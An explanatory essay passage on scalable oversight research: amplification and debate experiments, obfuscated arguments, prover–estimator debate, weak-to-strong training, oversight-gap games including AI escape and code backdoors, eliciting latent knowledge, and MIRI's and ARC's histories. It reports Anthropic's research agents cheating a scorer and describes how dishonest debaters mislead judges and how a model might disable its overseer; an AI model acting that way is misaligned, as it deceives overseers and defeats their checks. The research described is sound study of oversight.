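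People can also fool the mentors they imagine. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* lists several ways an AI could do the same. If the AI becomes more sophisticated but the imagined overseer doesn't, the AI may easily win arguments against the overseer. If the AI imagines the overseer in great detail, it may learn the overseer's blind spots and avoid only what the overseer would notice. A commenter on Byrnes's essay raised a related worry, that nothing would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what was actually good.

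Another commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated supervisor could understand well enough to repeat the experiments. This might help with unfamiliar technology, but only if the AI can explain its concepts in simpler terms, and Kosoy doubted something close to that. Byrnes says he has no plan for building a safe approval-directed AI and is looking for either a plan or a proof that none exists.

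## What happened when amplification and its relatives were tested?

Several of these objections concern what people and models can do, so experiments can test them. The algorithmic tests of 2018 showed that the training loop can be stable, but a short program split up all the tasks. Researchers still had to find out whether real work can be split up, whether a judge can tell which side is right in an argument between AI systems, and whether a weak overseer can supervise a much stronger model.

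Ought, the non-profit associated with the term "factored cognition", ran experiments on splitting up work. Citing Ought's 2020 work, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues wrote in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) that how far natural tasks can be split up was still an open question. Their own experiment, at OpenAI, extended the idea from toy problems to whole novels.

### Summarising a book without reading it

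The language model they used, GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), while the books in its training set averaged more than 100,000 words. A simple program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. The program also showed the model summaries of the preceding text for context.

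People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries it had produced. They judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised, which at higher levels of the tree was a set of earlier summaries. This saved a great deal of time, because reading a whole book took a person more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, together over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

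For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books published in 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. On a scale of 1 to 7, just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 per cent scored 5. People sometimes gave human summaries those scores too, but the model's summaries were significantly worse on average.

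Many of the failures came from splitting the books into passages. Shown only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, the model reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model could also miss a growing resentment between two characters, because each sign of it was too minor to include in a chapter summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. These failures are roughly what one would expect from Kosoy's objection about reasoning in small pieces.

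Errors also accumulated. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level of the tree. More worryingly for amplification, training on the upper levels didn't seem to help. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on the full tree. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why.

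Better ways of splitting the task might recover some of the loss. In a small side experiment, the researchers gave the model a question about the book at every level, so that it could keep whatever was relevant. They judged that 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the resulting summaries, compared with 10 from ordinary summaries. Amplification is closer to the question-led version, since the human chooses subquestions to suit the question, but this approach requires running the whole tree again for each new question.

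Wu and colleagues described their method as a specific form of iterated amplification, but it left out two important parts. A program split up the books, so nobody had to think of good subquestions. The researchers also did not distil the finished tree into a single model that could summarise a book directly. The experiment is good evidence that people can train a model on a task too long for them to check themselves, though with some loss of quality. Leading models can now read a whole novel at once, so summarising one no longer requires a tree. Splitting therefore matters mainly for work that is too difficult for the overseer, and the experiment is weaker evidence about that.

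### The flaw that nobody can find

Debate is supposed to save the judge from exploring the whole tree, because the debater who knows where the error is can lead the judge to it. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that when people played the game with questions about physics, dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement, which has no record of the later argument.

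They had no rule to stop one tactic, which they called the obfuscated argument. Suppose, for example, that the question is whether 8,051 is prime. If it were, dividing 2^8050 by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, so the honest debater knows that 8,051 is not prime, but this test doesn't reveal which numbers divide it.

The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because no whole number from 2 to 89 divides it. (If 8,051 is not prime, it must have a divisor in that range, because its square root is just under 90.) The debate might then go as follows:

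1. The dishonest debater splits the claim in two: nothing from 2 to 45 divides 8,051, and nothing from 46 to 89 does.
2. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false but not which, and guesses the first.
3. The dishonest debater keeps splitting, and after at most six more splits they reach a single number, say 31.
4. The judge checks that 31 does not divide 8,051, and the dishonest debater wins.

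In fact 8,051 is 83 × 97, so only one of the 88 possible routes would have exposed the error. The honest debater could try all 88 numbers here. A computer can also quickly test whether a 600-digit number is prime, but no known method can factor the hardest cases in a reasonable time. Both debaters would then know that the argument contained an error, but neither could find it.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater might explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about the physics arguments. A dishonest debater would choose a claim that was probably true if their answer was right and about 50 per cent likely if it was wrong, argue for it, and use it to support the answer. After several such steps, the debater would usually have some false claims to build on, without needing to know which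 ones. As far as the researchers could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been studying.

The judge cannot simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. In one honest argument, the tree had around 30 points with less than half of it written out. A dishonest critic can say that a sound argument must have a mistake somewhere, and an honest critic would say the same about an unsound one. To favour the honest side, a judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single point, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

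This is a serious limit on the original theory. The PSPACE theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know where the error is. If the debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, the judge can safely trust only their answers to problems in the much smaller class MA. For these problems, one debater can write out the whole argument and the judge can check it quickly using random choices. In practice, the argument must be either short enough to check or robust enough that it is wrong only if it contains many errors.

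Amplification has the same problem. The human might split a question into parts that include one the model can't answer, and nobody could tell the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one without working through all of it. Barnes and Christiano thought this might be "an important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate". Their result shows that the tactic works in ordinary argument, but it doesn't estimate how often judges would fall for it.

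Researchers then moved to debates between language models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that trials published in 2023 and 2024 found that debate with stronger models can make judges more accurate. In the paper's own version, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds and a third model judged them. On the TruthfulQA question set, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained no advantage. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth, greater capability made little difference for either judges or debaters.

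Persuasive debaters did not overwhelm the judges, which is encouraging. But the rules partly explain this result, because a debater that becomes more persuasive does so whether it has to defend the true side or the false one. The debates also lasted only three rounds, and the debaters did not split claims into ever smaller ones, so a dishonest debater had little opportunity to build the kind of argument that defeated the human debaters.

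### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offers a partial solution to the problem by changing who has to find the error. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If it is right, it earns more points the further off the estimate was. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim, with higher stakes each time, until a human judges the last one.

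Suppose a dishonest prover uses the argument about 8,051 and splits it into 88 subclaims straight away. The estimator has run the same test as the honest debater, so it starts by saying that 8,051 is almost certainly not prime. The prover loses points for this, because part of its reward depends on how well its answer agrees with the estimator's. The estimator then gives each of the 88 numbers a 1 in 88 chance of being a divisor. The prover can show that 31 is not a divisor, but it gains almost nothing because the estimate was off by only 1/88. To gain more, the prover would have to find the false subclaim.

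The new rules also create a difficulty for an honest prover. The number 8,053 is prime, and a prover could show this by checking the same 88 possible divisors. A dishonest estimator could give every subclaim a 1 in 88 chance of being false, which is enough to cast serious doubt on the conclusion. The prover can correct any one of these estimates but again gains almost nothing. This argument is therefore hard to tell from the false one under the protocol.

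*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore assumes that the honest prover can find a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being changed from its true answer, in any combination. The argument is *ρ*-stable if

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

The smaller *ρ* is, the more robust the argument. If *q* subclaims must all be true, *ρ* equals *q*, so the argument about 8,053 has a *ρ* of 88. For scientific evidence, *ρ* can be much smaller. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. A critic would have to overturn 100 of those 400 to eliminate the majority, which means changing each favourable study with a probability of one quarter. *ρ* is therefore 4, even though the argument has 600 parts.

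Stability also determines how long training takes. With *q* subclaims in each of *d* rounds, an opponent who picks subclaims at random needs about *q*^*d* debates to find an error. Prover–estimator debate needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates to produce a useful training signal. With ten subclaims per round, four rounds and a *ρ* of 2, that is roughly 16 debates instead of 10,000.

The guarantee also requires the honest prover to be able to answer every question its argument raises. In the theorem, an honest estimator needs computing power "comparable" to the prover's, but the bound grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the example that needs far fewer debates also has a very large bound on computing power. Real models might need much less than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show whether they do.

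When its assumptions fail, the protocol at least errs towards rejecting arguments. An honest estimator can still, on average, stop a false argument from winning even if the argument is unstable, but an honest prover may lose with a true argument that is unstable. The protocol may therefore be unable to settle some questions that both AI systems can answer.

The theorem's first version, from 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026. It leaves trials with language models to future work, so it is still unknown whether real arguments are stable enough. Its authors think the stability condition may fail for mathematical proofs, where every step matters, and suggest that computers could check those directly.

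### Do people judge better with an AI's help?

Amplification and debate both assume that an AI can help a person supervise another AI. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a very simple version of this idea, in which people worked on difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. These people did substantially better than the model alone and better than people without it. This showed that people can sometimes benefit from advice they can't fully trust, although the model was not trying to mislead them.

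Later attempts to train better assistants had mixed results. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike described two from his time at OpenAI. In the first, people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and the researchers trained a critic model to point them out. The critic missed far fewer of these bugs than ChatGPT did. The more important test was whether it helped people tell working programs from faulty ones without running the code. People did better on average with the critic, but the difference could have been due to chance, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

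The second experiment trained a model to write solutions that were easier to check. An "honest" model tried to solve school mathematics problems and convince a small verifier that it was right, while a "sneaky" one tried to pass off wrong solutions. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As this training went on, people given 45 seconds per problem became faster and more accurate at judging the honest model's solutions. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answers, people became less accurate at judging its solutions.

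Encouragingly, training against a small model also made the solutions clearer to people. But the honest model solved far fewer problems than it could have, which is the trade-off between safety and performance that critics of amplification had predicted. Leike suggested letting the model think in private first and then write a clear version, though the team had not tried this.

### Weak teachers and strong students

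A different approach leaves the overseer as weak as before and hopes that the stronger model will learn the right thing anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested it at OpenAI by having a small model stand in for the human. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A large model then learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

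gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right and the large model gets 90 per cent when it learns from correct answers. If the large model gets 75 per cent when it learns from the teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap.

That is about what happened when GPT-4 learned language tasks from labels produced by a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. The student did not just copy its teacher's mistakes, presumably because it had learned enough in pre-training to infer the intended task from the labels. Adding a loss term that rewarded confident predictions raised the figure to nearly 80 per cent.

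The method did much worse at reward modelling, the task that matters most here because developers use the predicted scores to train their systems. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will not work well once models are much more capable than people, but he pointed out that people are not just small models.

Burns and colleagues also gave reasons why the experiments might be too easy. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, but no such text will exist for abilities beyond human level. A future model might also be very good at imitating human errors, while GPT-4 had little training in imitating a small model's errors.

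Weak-to-strong generalisation and amplification work in almost opposite ways, though people often group them together. Amplification tries to give the student model a better training signal, while weak-to-strong training uses a poor signal and relies on the student's existing capabilities. Developers could use both, but success with one is little evidence that the other works.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported an attempt to have AI systems improve the method. Two researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising earlier techniques on a pair of small open models and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each with a slightly different suggestion about where to start. They ran their own experiments, shared results in a forum and could send any idea to a server that returned its score.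 After five days and a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, they had recovered 97 per cent of the gap.

The comparison is impressive but not quite fair to the people, who had much less total working time. It is also better evidence of how fast AI agents can search than of how well weak overseers can supervise. The server scored each idea using the correct answers, which nobody would have for work that people can't check.

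The agents had developed their two best methods on chat tasks. Anthropic then tested these methods on mathematics and programming, and the results were less impressive.

| Test | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Chat tasks | 97% of the gap | Not stated |
| Mathematics | 94% | 75% |
| Programming | 47% | Made performance worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system | No statistically significant improvement | Not tried |

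The last row matters most to anyone who hopes to use the method on a leading model. Anthropic cautioned that it had tried only one idea and scored it in a simple way, but it also said the agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they worked with.

Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether a program worked, but found that it could run the program and read off the result. The researchers could still understand what the agents had done, so they caught the cheating and disqualified these entries. Anthropic warned that researchers might not always be able to understand what agents do.

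### How large a gap can an overseer bridge?

Christiano's plan depends on a chain in which each trusted model helps supervise a slightly stronger one. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how often such a chain would hold. They had language models play four games in which one player tries to get away with something and the other, the overseer, tries to stop it. They gave every model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, then

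chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The table gives the estimated chance of success when the most capable system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general capability. The estimates assume the best number of intermediate steps for each game.

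| Game | The overseer's job | Who gained more from greater capability? | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | The overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among a group of players | The overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | The opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | The overseer | 9.4% |

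As the gap grows, the chance of success generally falls. Debate looks much better than the others, but its chance of success settles at around 50 per cent, about what a judge would achieve by tossing a coin.

Splitting oversight into smaller steps can make it less likely to succeed. Suppose overseers and opponents of equal general capability are evenly matched, and each extra point of capability adds one point of skill at the game. An overseer 400 points behind its opponent then wins about 9 per cent of the time. Adding intermediate models 100 points apart raises the chance at each step to 36 per cent, but all four steps have to succeed, and the chance of that is less than 2 per cent.

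If the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal capability, perhaps because checking work is easier than hiding a flaw in it, a single step becomes an even match. Two steps of 200 points succeed about 58 per cent of the time, and four steps about 52 per cent. Christiano's argument from small gaps therefore also requires the overseer to have a real advantage at equal capability, and even then adding steps can lower the chance of success.

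These figures are not forecasts for real AI systems. The researchers measured single games and calculated the results of longer chains from lines fitted to the data, assuming that each step is independent. They also told the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might behave quite differently. In the programming game, more capable models won more often mainly because their altered programs were more likely to still work. When a program did work, they were no better than weaker models at hiding the flaw.

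### What developers use in training

The work on books came closest of these experiments to training a leading model by iterated amplification, since it used GPT-3, which was among the most capable language models of its day. But it lacked human-led splitting and distillation, so it was not the method that Christiano and colleagues had described.

Developers' public descriptions of how they train their main products mostly concern simpler methods. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) introduced the leading ideas for scalable oversight as directions that "may have not yet been implemented generally". By July 2024 Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, could list several ways AI systems helped to supervise other AI systems: scoring answers during training, monitoring models after release, and giving feedback in "constitutional AI", a method in which a model judges answers against written principles.

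All of this is AI-assisted feedback, which, like amplification, is based on the hope that AI can help people supervise AI. But amplification also uses AI to help a person split up a hard question and then trains a successor on the combined answers, while a model that scores an answer in one step does neither.

None of these accounts names a leading model trained by the full loop. This is weak evidence that no developer uses it, because companies publish only part of what they do.

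The failures of today's models don't test amplification directly. Developers disclosed several kinds of unwanted behaviour in 2026, of which the cheating by Anthropic's research agents is a fairly mild example. Such cases show that current training can produce a capable model that tries to get around its instructions when doing so earns a higher score. This is a reason to worry about distilling by reward, since that version of amplification also trains a model to score well. But evidence against amplification would have to show that an overseer assisted by many copies of a model rewarded the cheating too.

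## What became of the two programmes, and did they converge?

By the summer of 2024, the people who had started the two programmes had largely stopped working on them. MIRI had turned to public advocacy and was parting with its agent-foundations team, while Christiano had taken a job in government. Both had first tried to improve their original ideas.

### MIRI's attempt to replace gradient descent

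In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research that it hoped would lead to working software. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". MIRI wanted a method as general as gradient descent, but with results that people could understand and direct at a chosen goal. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Researchers would test them by writing programs, many in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic. MIRI continued its work on embedded agency at the same time.

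Soares did not expect the new methods to compete with machine learning on speed or cost. He judged progress by deconfusion, which meant becoming able to think about a concept without getting muddled. His example was infinity. A ten-year-old may wonder what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity", and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. A student today can avoid the confusion by learning the concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out, without being as clever as Cantor.

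The example depends on people passing the concepts on, but at about the same time MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default. Soares acknowledged that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He also said he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, in which the Löbian obstacle arises for agents that build successors like themselves. He wrote that a paper on it would come out eventually, and perhaps soon.

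Soares was optimistic about the new work, and wrote that nobody involved expected it to end soon. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted his verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly to meet the deadline they thought the field faced. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or started something else.

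This failure is strong evidence against precise specification as a justification for HRAD. Precise specification requires somebody to build a capable AI on principles they understand, and a well-funded team that believed in the idea tried to lay the foundations for this and gave up. The failure is weaker evidence against deconfusion, which doesn't require a replacement for gradient descent. Because MIRI kept the details private, other researchers had little chance to work out which of Soares's three explanations was right.

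MIRI kept publishing new theory in the meantime, and picked out two ideas from 2020 as the most interesting. One was Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", which drops the assumption that an agent has a fixed boundary. A frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each thing its surroundings could do, and the resulting world in each cell. The same situation can have several tables. For example, the agent could be a whole company in one table and a single employee in another, with the rest of the company as part of the surroundings.

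The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. It addresses the problem that the truth may not be among the hypotheses an agent considers, as happens to AIXI when its world contains another AIXI. Suppose every second digit in a sequence is 0 and the others follow no pattern the agent could learn. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to every digit, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify that every second digit is 0 and leave the rest open. The agent then chooses the action whose worst-case result is best. Kosoy hoped this would let researchers apply the mathematics of learning to problems it had not seemed to fit.

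### From research to advocacy

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for more promising plans and supported its remaining research on a smaller scale. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

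Besides doubting their own research, Soares and Yudkowsky say in MIRI's strategy update (MIRI, 2024) that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would rather humanity first enhanced human intelligence, for example by running human minds on computers, and left alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

The agent-foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) announced this in a newsletter, saying that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of work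 for a little over a month and had not yet found funding, so he invited readers to support his research through Patreon.

A reader of the announcement asked why an organisation that wanted a halt would drop the research that the extra time was for. The question was fair, since a halt doesn't solve alignment by itself. Someone at MIRI replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders no longer had enough hope in agent foundations in particular. The same person still thought it was good on balance that the work existed. MIRI's stated objection was about timing, which doesn't show that the theory is wrong. But HRAD's advocates had argued that people needed the theory before powerful AI arrived, so a theory that comes too late fails by their own standard.

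Lack of money doesn't explain the change, at least in MIRI's later years. Near the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million in reserve. It had a communications team of roughly seven and a governance team that was drafting an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. Its main project had been *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares. It projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, a category that includes most of its governance work. It still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

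Donors then gave MIRI much more. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $3.4 million from the fundraiser and its matching grant, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. These gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, and it planned to hire. The recent posts listed on its website are about the extinction threat, China's position on AI governance, and a new channel for AI news.

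Researchers now do this kind of theory mostly on their own or in small groups. The members of MIRI's former team left to continue their work independently. An adviser to the team, commenting on the departure, thought they would most likely form an umbrella organisation to host individuals, because they had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda. ALTER (2024), an Israeli research organisation, reported that infra-Bayesian work was continuing, some of it by participants in a training programme for new alignment researchers. It was also enthusiastic about new funding from ARIA, the British government's research agency. Wyeth and Hutter's theorems about AIXI show that the mathematics is still advancing, but no well-funded institution is still committed to carrying out the 2014 agenda.

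### Christiano's route from OpenAI to government

Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded ARC, which worked on theory and started a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. The group later became a separate organisation, METR. In 2023 Christiano published his views on AI regulation and on responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to particular safeguards before building or releasing more capable systems. By June 2024 he was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, according to the newsletter in which MIRI announced the end of its own team.

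Christiano and MIRI had both moved towards policy, but with different expectations. In a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022, Christiano predicted that alignment would receive between 5 and 50 per cent of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour guessed 1 to 5 per cent. Christiano also thought that a clear laboratory demonstration could persuade the leading companies to slow down, such as one in which a model behaved well while its overseer could correct it, then disabled the overseer as soon as it could. In his typical bad scenario, he expected such concerns to delay the companies by one or two years. MIRI wanted governments to stop them altogether.

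### Getting a network to report what it knows

In late 2021, ARC published its first big theoretical problem, eliciting latent knowledge. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the security camera will show. Another part searches for actions after which the camera will show the diamond in its place.

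The search might find a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. A person watching the forecast would see a diamond and approve the plan. But a good predictor probably contains the information that the diamond is gone, since it had to model the theft to forecast the picture. This information is its latent knowledge, and the problem is how to train the system to report it.

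An obvious method is to add a "reporter", a further network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People supply the correct answers for cases they understand, and gradient descent trains the reporter to match them. At least two very different reporters would do well:

- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor knows about the diamond and puts it into words.
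- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers whenever people judge a case correctly, so developers can't use those cases to tell which reporter they have trained. When people mislabel some cases, training favours the human simulator, which tells people what they already believe. If a trick fools people in 100 of 10,000 training cases, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches 9,900.

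This problem grew out of "informed oversight", one of the two problems Christiano told Yudkowsky he needed to solve. In a simplified version of his plan from 2022, one part of a network proposes plans and another part helps people evaluate them. Alfour asked how the evaluator would keep up with a planner that was learning new techniques. Christiano answered that the two would share their internals and see the same data, so anything that helped one learn should help the other. His own work concerned the exception, where the planner has implicitly understood something that the evaluator doesn't use in its answers.

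Eliciting latent knowledge also changes the overseer's task. In amplification, a tree of people and copies must be able to reason its way to whatever the new model knows. If gradient descent gives a network knowledge that nobody can break down into steps, the tree will miss it. A direct translator would let people use this knowledge without reconstructing it. Kosoy thought Christiano was motivated partly by doubts about whether safer methods could stay competitive. She also said that, as far as she knew, the work had not produced a complete solution even by his own standards. ARC offered prizes for ideas in 2022, but nobody found a training method that survived its search for counterexamples.

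### Explanations that are not proofs

ARC's second problem is to define a heuristic argument, a formal explanation, short of a proof, of why a network behaves as it does. Proofs about large networks are probably infeasible, but people often make reasonable estimates without proof by assuming that quantities are unrelated until they find a connection.

Suppose a system causes harm only if two internal checks both fail, and each fails on 1 input in 1,000. With no other information, one would multiply the two and estimate that both fail on 1 input in a million. Then somebody notices that both checks rely on the same internal signal, which is wrong on 1 input in 10,000. Whenever it is wrong, both checks fail. If the remaining failures are independent, the new estimate is

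0.0001 + 0.9999 × (0.0009 ÷ 0.9999)² ≈ 0.000101

or about 1 in 9,900, which is roughly a hundred times the first estimate. A further discovery could change it again. A proof, once correct, never needs revising, but a heuristic argument gives the best estimate that follows from the connections found so far. ARC wants an algorithm that takes a network and a set of such observations and produces the estimate.

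Besides estimating the chance of failures too rare to turn up in testing, ARC hoped to detect when a network does something familiar for an unfamiliar reason. Ordinarily, the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief swaps the diamond for a photograph of it, the forecast looks the same, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for it. That mismatch could trigger an alarm without anyone translating the predictor's concepts into human ones.

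Kosoy was sceptical of both this project and amplification because she thought most reasoning isn't like formal proof. Her objection is weaker for this project, because a heuristic argument is about a fixed mathematical object and a computer could in principle check every step. But a network may have learned concepts that take a very long explanation to describe, and the argument could then be too long to find.

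In 2025 ARC stated part of its hope as a precise conjecture about circuits that turn 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits and never give the same output for two different inputs. Such a circuit is *special* if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, 2^20 inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit would give each a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. A random circuit would therefore produce about 1,024 such outputs on average, and the chance of it producing none is far below 1 in 10^400. So if somebody finds a special circuit, something in its structure should explain why it is special.

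The conjecture is that a fast checking program exists that accepts at least one reasonably short explanation for each special circuit and rejects every explanation for at least 99 per cent of random circuits. ARC allows the checker to be wrong occasionally because most complexity theorists doubt that short proofs exist for every fact of this kind. Nobody has proved the conjecture. If something like it is false, a network could behave in a very unlikely way with no explanation short enough to find, and ARC's plan would be in serious trouble.

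Later that year ARC adopted a practical standard for explanations. The usual way to learn how a network behaves on average is to run it on many random inputs, but a failure that happens once in a billion runs takes about a billion runs to observe. ARC asked whether an estimate based on the network's weights could be at least as accurate as random sampling using the same amount of computation. Its early progress was on simple cases, such as very wide networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training creates connections that a good estimate must account for.

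In January 2026 ARC released a collection of tiny trained networks as test cases. One family finds the second-largest number in a short list. ARC more or less fully understood a network for lists of three, which has 32 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), but despite substantial effort had not fully understood one for lists of ten, which has 432. GPT-3 had 175 billion. ARC's standard for understanding is unusually strict, and researchers with looser standards can say useful things about much larger networks. But a plan to use a network's structure to estimate the risk of catastrophe needs something close to ARC's standard, which ARC can so far meet only for networks far too small to be dangerous.

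### Were they ever rivals?

The two programmes competed for researchers and money, but the same people often worked on both. Soares said MIRI had contributed to conceptual advances including reflective oracles and the result about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. Christiano co-wrote the papers on both. He had also worked with Yudkowsky on an early attempt to let a logical system assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs.

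People at MIRI also worked on Christiano's ideas. In 2020, the year MIRI gave up on its own replacement for gradient descent, Hubinger was doing some of the most careful work on amplification there. He wrote *An overview of 11 proposals* that year and called it probably his biggest project of the year. MIRI also lists his attempt to combine amplification with debate, an argument that the imitation version of amplification has a safe objective, and work on which classes of problem HCH could solve.

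Taylor had suggested in 2017 that each programme could supply what the other lacked. She defined a "learning problem" as one where people could score an answer with less than about two weeks of work. Ordinary training suits such problems. Many important questions cannot be scored this way, but people seem to have simple rules of reasoning that work for them anyway. For instance, scientists make predictions about distant galaxies, though nobody can go there and check.

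Taylor proposed that theorists should look for an algorithm that finds such rules, even if it is too slow to be practical. Something like ALBA, an early version of iterated amplification, could then distil it into a fast neural network. Christiano mostly agreed that the problem needed an agent-foundations approach, though not MIRI's current one. Taylor thought this agreement was a great deal of progress, but said her own picture of how the pieces would fit together was vague.

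One difficulty is that distillation needs examples to learn from, so the slow algorithm must at least be able to run. If it took a day to answer each question, a thousand computers could produce 10,000 training examples in ten days. AIXI would never produce one. A logical inductor would, but because its guarantees hold only eventually, its early answers could be worthless for training. Taylor's synthesis therefore needs a slow algorithm that gives trustworthy answers in a known amount of time, which MIRI's theorists never found.

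Christiano went further in the discussion of Dewey's assessment, writing that a solution to agent foundations would definitely solve the amplification step as well, but not the other way round. Wei Dai didn't see how this followed, because a theory of how an agent keeps its goals while modifying itself seemed to offer little help to a group of people who had only a short time to think and didn't know their own values.

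Christiano explained that MIRI's traditional goal was to break thinking down into steps simple enough for a computer to carry out, such as making one logical deduction or changing the probability of one hypothesis. Amplification only needs steps that a person can carry out, which include all of these. For example, a helper told to make a hypothesis four times as likely relative to its rivals can change odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 4 to 9 without knowing what the hypothesis is. A group of helpers could therefore follow MIRI's procedure by hand. Amplification should be the easier problem because people can also do things that nobody knows how to program.

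Dai was still not convinced. The solution might tell the helpers to search through possible plans and pick the one that scores highest on their utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, but people don't have such a function. Helpers comparing two transit systems could follow a procedure to predict journey times and demolitions, but to choose between the systems they would also need to know how many minutes saved are worth one demolished house.

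Dai was right that Christiano had shown less than he claimed. A theory of reasoning would cover how the helpers should think, but not what they should aim for. Helpers who mechanically followed its steps without understanding them would also be like the workers in Yudkowsky's Chinese Room Bureaucracy, where nobody's good intentions affect the result, so amplification would be only as safe as the theory.

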